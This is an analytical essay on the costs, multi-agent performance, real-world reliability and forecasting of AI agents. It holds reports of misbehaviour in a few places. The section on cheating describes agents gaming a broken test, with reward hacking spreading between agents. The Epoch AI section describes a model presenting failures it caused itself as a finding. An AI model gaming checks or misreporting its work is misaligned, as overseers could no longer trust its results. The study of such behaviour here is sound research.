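At $60 an attempt and a 50% success rate, each success costs $120 on average, the same as one hour of the engineer's time. For a task that would take the engineer a day, the agent is much cheaper, provided that checking its results costs little.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents would remain cheaper than people. If horizons triple each year while the cost of reaching them grows fivefold, agents become more expensive relative to people. Ord proposed tracking an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the time a person would need to do it.

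Ord asked METR how much it had spent on each model, but METR replied that the totals would mislead him. To find the best possible performance, it keeps running agents after their results have levelled off, sometimes far longer than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against cost. Grok 4's hourly cost was 40 cents at its cheapest point but $13 where its performance began to level off. GPT-5's rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's was $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considered moderate evidence that costs were growing exponentially.

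I think the evidence is weaker than that. The highest costs are for OpenAI models, and Ord noted that METR had apparently estimated those costs from the prices of o1, an older model. The chart also shows the most an agent may spend on a task, which can be far more than it usually spends. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and needs a $100 limit to finish a few eight-hour tasks. Dividing $100 by two hours gives $50 an hour, even if its typical two-hour task costs only $5. The successes on eight-hour tasks raise the horizon only a little, but the calculation includes their full cost.

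Redwood Research distinguishes two reasons why spending on an agent can rise. The first is that its tasks get longer. An agent that uses twice as many tokens on a task that would take a person twice as long costs the same per hour of human work, so this kind of growth can continue without making agents less competitive. The second, more concerning reason is that the agent's compute costs more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood expects this to happen near a model's limits, even on tasks that are easy to check. There, eight times the compute might only double the length of the tasks an agent can complete, which would quadruple the cost per hour of human work.

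AISI's finding that the tokens an agent needs grow no faster than the time a human needs favours the first explanation, for tasks that agents complete. It doesn't settle the question, because it uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task. It also counts tokens rather than dollars, and a stronger model may cost more per token.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost from the start, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero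 to $3,000.

METR suggests that agents may find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has fewer left to find. Experiments on rented chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have reduced their cost by less than a third. The Decoder puts the total cost of human effort on the contest at about $250,000, and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

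Inference costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about work by Epoch AI. At that rate, a new ability that costs ten times what users will pay would become affordable in 12 to 17 months. Falling prices are compatible with Ord's concern. METR's review of ways to measure agents (2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, while the best available performance keeps requiring higher spending. *OpenRUA* also notes that cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper results, because a model may need more of them or fail more often.

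### When training and inference can replace each other

A developer can often get the same result from a large model that works briefly or a smaller one that works longer. Inference costs recur with every task, so the better choice depends on how much people will use the model. If T is training compute and I is inference compute per task, the two options use the same total after n tasks, where

$$n = \frac{T_{\text{large}} - T_{\text{small}}}{I_{\text{small}} - I_{\text{large}}}$$

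Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per task, and the smaller one took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the rough conversion in Ord's argument about RL, 100 times less pretraining requires 1,000 times more inference, or 10²⁰ FLOP per task. The formula then gives a break-even point of about a million tasks. The smaller model needs less total compute for a few experiments, but a popular product would quickly pass a million tasks, after which the large model needs less.

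More inference can replace training only while the weaker model still makes progress, which usually requires that it has some chance of finding each necessary step and some way to recognise it. In the example above, 10²⁰ FLOP gives a model with 10 billion active parameters 5 billion tokens, 50 times the largest budget in McFadyen and colleagues' study. Many models stop improving long before that. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones before it had used all its tokens. Where more inference does help, a model trained with little compute can be more capable than its training compute suggests. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines the problem this creates for legal thresholds based on training compute.

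Training can also replace inference, as when newer models solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, but this too has a limit. A model can learn in training how shops usually calculate discounts, but it still has to read this shop's code and test results. It also has to write the repair, and for a large program even the shortest correct version may take many thousands of tokens.

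## What do repeated attempts and teams of agents add?

Parallel scaling means running several attempts or agents at once instead of letting one attempt run longer. It saves time, and each agent starts with an empty context. How much more the agents achieve depends on whether they fail on the same tasks and whether anyone can tell which of them succeeded.

### The repeated-attempts formula

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

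$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can find a correct answer among them. The online shop has automated tests, so its owner could run ten agents and keep a repair that passes. If the agents instead wrote business plans that nobody could judge, the owner would have to pick one at random, which succeeds with probability p, the same as a single attempt. For questions with short answers, a majority vote can replace the judge if the right answer is more common than any one wrong answer.

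Most real checks make some mistakes. If a check accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose an attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being right (p), and a wrong answer has a 5% chance of being accepted (f). Only 17% of the accepted answers are then right. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change the share that are right, so someone has to sort through a growing number of them.

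Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research, on 700 problems listed as open. According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions, and the project addressed 13 problems, about one for every 16 candidates. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* contrasts this result with the agent's successes, which include disproving a decade-old conjecture. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

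### Why retries disappoint

Even with a perfect check, the formula is too optimistic if one uses an agent's average success rate for p. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours and always failed another third. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the remaining third. Its average is then 50%, but retries can help only on that third:

| Attempts | Formula with p = 50% | Three equal groups of tasks |
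|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 67% |

The success rate in the last column can't exceed 67%, however many attempts are made, because a third of the tasks are impossible. A failure is evidence that the task is one of these. After one failed attempt, the chance that the next succeeds is 17% rather than 50%, so each success from a retry costs about three times as much as the average rate suggests.

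Some of this happens whenever tasks differ in difficulty, because the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over the tasks is then higher than (1 − p)ᵏ calculated with the average p, so the formula predicts too few failures. The 67% limit isn't exact either, since METR runs each task only six times. An agent with a 5% chance on a task would fail all six runs 74% of the time but almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred. More retries can therefore uncover rare successes, though they use more compute.

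Work by Jorgensen and colleagues suggests that if an attempt fails because its budget is too small, another attempt of the same length will probably fail too, and a longer one is the better use of tokens.

### Ways to organise several agents

Suppose the shop's discount bug affects the website, the phone app and the invoices. Three agents could each attempt the whole repair independently, and we could then use the tests to choose one. A lead agent could instead give each part to a different subagent and combine the results. Or three agents could work as peers, each proposing a repair, reading the others' proposals and revising its own.

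Delegation lets a team of agents read more than would fit in one agent's context. But each agent has only what it has read itself and what the others put in their messages. For example, a subagent that changes how a website rounds prices may break its invoices because it hasn't seen the invoice code.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared these arrangements. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in teams, usually of three. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools and about the same total budget for reasoning. Besides teams with a lead agent and teams of peers, they tested a hybrid of the two and a team of independent agents, whose outputs a program joined together without voting or checking. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

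| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents | Independent agents, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

In financial analysis, the lead agent's team scored 81% higher than a single agent in relative terms. The work is easy to divide, so one subagent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

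Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, by 39% to 70%. The steps in these tasks depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work to do.

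Independent agents did worse than a single agent on four of the six benchmarks. This fits the point about recognition, because the setup had no way to pick out the right answer. Each agent also had only part of the budget, so the result is weak evidence of how well full-length attempts with a good check would do.

The budgets were small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while single agents now often get millions of tokens. Dividing a small budget three ways may hurt more than dividing a large one. The single agents and teams were also not fully matched, since single agents took about 7 turns per task and teams took 11 to 44.

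### Is there a rule for when teams help?

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, and it fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software tests. But the result that passes their strictest statistical check is only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well. The result that extra agents help less on those tasks doesn't pass (p = 0.105). The 45% figure is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb, and whether the work divides into separate parts seems a better guide to whether more agents will help.

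Their full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out from fitting. It did worse on newer models. On the web research test, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The models scored 45%, 36% and 34% alone, and 48%, 50% and 48% in their best teams. With 100 tasks per test, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and picking the best of four teams favours lucky results. Still, the 14-point gains for the two Gemini models are large enough to suggest that teams can still help better models.

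With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at teams of seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total token use kept rising beyond that size, and lower token use per agent doesn't show that the applications were better.

Adding agents brought little benefit in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), in which five models operated microscopes in 15 tests. Two agents passed about as often as one but used up to 10,000 more tokens per test, and adding a third did not consistently help. Pairs also exceeded their time or action limits more often than single agents, which is consistent with earlier reports of agents continuing after they finish a task.

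### Anthropic's research team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, reports much better results for teams. A lead agent plans the search, sends subagents to look in different places and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

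This system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent used about 4 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The 90% gain therefore combines the effects of teamwork and a larger token budget, which makes it hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' results. Anthropic attributes the system's success mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

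Using the extra tokens may still have required a team, since a single agent's context would fill up and the work would take far longer. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But early versions wasted a lot of effort. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, and when the lead agent's instructions were vague, several subagents ran the same searches. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams because, compared with research, it has fewer parts that agents can do separately.

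Models have since had more practice at delegation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating without being told to. The 2025 account is therefore a better guide to which tasks suit a team than to how well current models coordinate.

### Does talking help, or only trying more often?

A team of agents may beat a single answer from one agent only because it makes more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra attempts. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over repeated samples from the same kind of model. When compared against repeated samples or at a matched budget, teams scored about four points lower on average.

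In one of the audited studies, accuracy was about three points lower after five agents debated than when their first answers were simply put to a majority vote. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time, the majority vote was right 74.7% of the time, and the result after debate was right 71.5% of the time. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would credit it with a gain of 4.5 points, even though voting without debate gained more.

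Debate can do this when agents persuade each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, that share changes by

$$\Delta p = (1-p)a - pb$$

Accuracy therefore falls whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a at 20% and b at 10%, this threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 75% accuracy loses 2.5 points in the first round, even though each wrong agent is twice as likely to change its answer as each right one.

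Agents that all start with the same text also have no new facts to tell each other, so they add only computation, which repeated samples add too. Anthropic's subagents and the financial analysts read different documents, so they could give the lead agent information it lacked. But separate information is not enough on its own. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence, their debate did worse than random guessing among the four answers.

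### A team that proved a theorem

In December 2026 Google DeepMind's Cogentic, a system of many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in a quadratic field, a number system that also includes the square root of some whole number. With the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with a finite structure called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group occurs.

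The new proof concerns the elements of a class group that cancel out when combined with themselves five times. It shows that the average number of these elements is exactly 2 for fields built from square roots of negative numbers. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that mathematicians solved the same problem for three in 1971 and then made no comparable advance for 55 years. They could not even show that the average for five was finite.

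Cogentic's proof is 191 pages long, and a 70-page companion paper shows, among other things, that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have class groups whose size is divisible by three. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A wrong proof fails this check however convincing it looks, so the check removes most of the sorting that Aletheia's 212 candidates required.

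According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and also used Aletheia 2, a newer version of the maths agent. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Cogentic had produced six papers from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. These results show that a team of agents can do original research where a reliable check exists. Measuring how much the teamwork contributed would require a comparison with a single agent given the same model and budget.

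### How cheating spreads

Making many attempts becomes a weakness rather than an advantage when the check is faulty. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which correct code always failed one broken test. The agents could submit honest code anyway or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the broken test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule.

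Suppose 16 such agents work independently and a program keeps whichever answer passes. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. The program would then keep a cheating answer, because no honest answer can pass.

Agents that see each other's work do not act independently, which makes the problem much worse. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

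Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. None of the code carried an "accepted" label. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the broken test, cheating reached only 12%.

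The experiments show that testing one agent alone can miss how the same model behaves in a team. They don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because there was no honest way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

The effect also depends on what agents carry forward. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the broken test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

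## Do the measured gains carry over to real work?

Agents do a large and growing amount of real work, but they do it less well than their test scores suggest. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index failed to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. Data from inside OpenAI and Google also suggest that agents are dependable only on much shorter tasks at work than in tests. Estimates of the gap vary widely, and the largest ones compare quantities that aren't quite equivalent.

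### How test tasks differ from work

Suppose the owner of the online shop had written only that some customers' totals looked wrong. Before changing any code, a programmer would have to find out which totals, whether the shop wants discounts and free shipping to combine, and who has to approve a change to the invoices. Some answers might be in old emails, and others might be known only to a colleague. In a test, the instructions include these answers, and a program checks whether the repair works.

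METR writes its tasks this way to be fair to both the agents and the people it times. Its original study found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

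In January 2026 one of the time horizon study's main authors published a list of its limitations for METR. One limitation concerns reinforcement learning. Developers can train models on tasks similar to any that a program can grade, so to avoid overstating real performance, a test needs more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use for training, and these are hard to build. Measured horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models process screen images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Better-paid jobs should usually take more hours, and the author could not explain the result.

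### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a direct test of whether agents can do a job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. Epoch AI scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task to the model.

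*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November Hong reported on a round that included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the standard.

A model that scores 65% may still rarely complete a whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Much of the score may also come from the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

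Automatic scoring easily misses mistakes like these. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

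Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample. The average also understates progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

### Work that no program can score

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues also moved towards open-ended work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Such designs are hard to check automatically because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters and leave no easy way to cheat. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments.

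According to Newsroom America, the models were worse than people at rating the arguments. METR's staff would not use any of the AI-designed evaluations, but designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is probably a minimum standard of quality, since a design can apparently pass it even if METR would not use it.

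The change over a year is evidence that RL's emphasis on checkable tasks has not stopped progress on other work. It does not show how fast that progress is, because a move up a verbal scale cannot be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR has been adding other tests of this kind. One of the five tasks in its September assessment of Opus 5.5 used a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

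### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents on thousands of real tasks, which outside testers cannot do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers used coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices. The whole research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

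OpenAI had an AI agent classify these sessions by whether the task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the report found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable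 tasks in METR's original suite.

A success rate of 46% can save surprisingly little time. If a person needs T minutes for a task and a minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, and does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, then

$$\text{expected human time} = a + (1-p)\,T$$

If a person spends an hour instructing and checking an agent on a three-hour task, and does the task themselves when the agent fails, they spend 157 minutes on average at a 46% success rate and 96 minutes at 80%. Below 33%, using the agent takes longer than doing the task without it. In practice people often rescue a failed attempt instead of starting again, as OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest, so the real saving may be larger. METR argues that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes in them are serious or hard to spot.

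Google published comparable data on task length in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam infers from these data that agents inside Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. The corresponding figure for OpenAI is about 12 minutes.

The 12-minute figure is for 80% reliability. It is compatible with OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, because the intern works under human direction and need not succeed every time.

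### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about what agents can do. He uses each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the 80% time horizon METR would have measured, then divides that by the horizon in the company's own data. The table gives his ratios and the horizons calculated from them.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
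| 80% horizon in company data | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Converted 80% horizon for the same models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The ratios in the last row are less fair, because they compare a company's agents with the best models from any developer. Matching the models removes about three quarters of the apparent gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to mark them as passed or failed, and such tasks are tidier than real work.

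His general point is consistent with METR's own warnings and with Epoch AI's test. The figures of 33 and 41 are much less well supported, because "80% horizon" means different things in the two datasets.

### Are the two horizons comparable?

METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's classifier uses the record of a session to estimate how long a person would have taken. If that estimate is for a researcher who already knows the project, the classifier may give 20 minutes for a task that would take METR's contractors an hour. This difference alone would make the internal horizon look a third as long.

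Researchers also tend to delegate harder work once agents do well on easy work, whereas METR gives every model the same suite. The success rate on two-hour tasks could therefore stay flat even as agents improve, because the two-hour tasks have become harder. This may explain some of the slow growth from June to October.

Another problem is that real requests include some that nobody could complete. The data may be missing, the researcher's idea may be wrong, or a server may be down. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters so much at 80%. Take an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tasks that are possible, and a k of 0.6 in METR's formula. Now add a share of impossible tasks at every length:

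| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 28 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 15% | 22 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 17 hours | none |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on very short tasks. The impossible requests cut its 80% horizon by 90% and its 50% horizon by less than half, although its ability has not changed. METR reviews and repairs its tasks, so its suite should contain few impossible ones. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the requests in their data is impossible.

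The converted horizons may also be inaccurate, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, whereas the ECI also covers other subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 overall, 164 for software and 170 for maths. Converting the overall score would therefore overstate Astra's horizon on METR's tasks.

METR's 80% horizons may be too long. Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the 80% horizon on a realistic mix of tasks would be about ten times shorter. Applying the full correction to the converted horizons would reduce the ratio of 33 to about 3. METR has since corrected its fitting procedure, so a tenfold reduction is probably too large.

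Human completion time is also a poor measure of difficulty for tasks this short. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that it barely predicted difficulty for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and both companies' horizons fall in that range. If this also holds for the companies' internal tasks, a small change in the success rate could move a 12-minute horizon to 3 minutes or 25.

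The 50% horizon avoids some of these problems. Unaided agents succeeded on 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, which puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer suite, nearly 20 times as long. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the gap would be about tenfold, and differences in human times could reduce it further. The models and dates also don't match exactly. A gap of several-fold still seems likely, which would not be unusual, since one model's horizons differ by a factor of 40 or more between software and on-screen computer work.

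Naam is right to ask for more data. He could include little about Anthropic because the company has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, which suggests larger practical effects than one might expect from Naam's horizons. Both can be right, because agents that are reliable only on short tasks can still speed up research a lot if a researcher runs many at once and fixes their failures.

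### Does more code mean more finished work?

Another approach is to measure what people produce with agents, regardless of task length. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster, and that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

More code and more experiments don't necessarily mean better research, because both counts include work that led nowhere. OpenAI itself considers such figures easy to collect but hard to interpret.

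Agents seem to remove some delays. Researchers now post less often in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they have not taken their questions to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them.

Even so, faster coding may do little for the finished product if the rest of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release and becomes v times faster, then

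$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/v}$$

Suppose coding is 40% of the work at a software company, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and so on. If agents make coding three times as fast, the company could release about 36% more software in the same time. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 67%.

OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

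### Uneven ability or slow organisations?

One explanation for the gap between benchmark results and real work is that RL improves models most on tasks where a program can check the result, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. Another is that users need time to change how they work. Hong and colleagues also point to the models' limitations, suggesting that AI's economic impact may lag behind its benchmark scores because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix each mistake.

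Slow organisational change cannot explain the results at Epoch AI and METR, because a company does not have to reorganise before a model can draw a clear chart or notice that its own token budget has spoiled an experiment. The models delivered the work, and experts judged it inadequate. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

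Verifiability only partly explains the models' performance. A program can check inference code for speed and correctness, yet OpenAI's agents failed three quarters of the complex inference-code tasks. Those tasks may require knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, or may simply be very hard. If agents lack that knowledge, better access to documents and past decisions might help them a lot, even if RL never gets better at teaching judgment.

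OpenAI's records give some support to the organisational explanation. At the start of 2026 its median researcher used coding agents only modestly, and before June the agents' total running time was still below the time that people worked. If habits took months to change at a company that builds agents, other organisations may well take longer. But the models also improved during those months, so the figures cannot separate the effect of changing habits from the effect of better models.

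A user's skill may also affect how much an agent can do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts may give better instructions, or they may bring more suitable tasks.

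Organisations can adapt quickly once a model is good enough at a whole task, as Epoch AI did with its basic charts. But Epoch AI is a small organisation that studies AI. A bank might need new software, a security review and someone to take responsibility for errors before it could automate a similar task.

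## How are future gains forecast, and how good are the forecasts?

Most forecasts of agents' future capabilities extrapolate from an existing trend. More elaborate ones model what drives the trend, such as compute and researchers' work, so that they can account for a slowdown in either or for AI taking over some of the research. Forecasters now disagree most about how much AI already speeds up its own development.

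### Extending the line

If the longest time horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target h after

$$t = d \times \log_2(h/h_0)$$

months. A working month is about 167 hours. That is a little over two doublings from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, which means tenfold growth a year, those doublings take about 7 months. At 7 months per doubling, or 3.3-fold growth a year, they take 14. The table adds a working year of 2,000 hours and repeats the sums for 80% success, starting from 4 hours, the 80% horizon that METR's formula gives if k is 0.6.

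| Target | Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 4 hours | 19 months | 38 months |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 20 months | 40 months |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | 4 hours | 32 months | 63 months |

Agents could therefore become able to complete month-long tasks in June 2027 or in January 2030, depending on the trend and success rate used. Errors in the starting horizon matter less. If the true starting horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date in the 50% rows becomes one doubling time later.

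The doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts. On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a line fitted to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, and one fitted to models since 2024 gives 89 days, so the forecast wait for month-long tasks is either 9 or 6 months. Epoch AI found strong evidence that the rate of progress had changed on three of four measures, including METR's horizons. The best fit for those three was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so a single line fitted to both groups gives the wrong slope for each. But the steeper line covers a short period, and part of its slope may come from one-off growth in reinforcement learning's share of compute.

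### Could the line bend?

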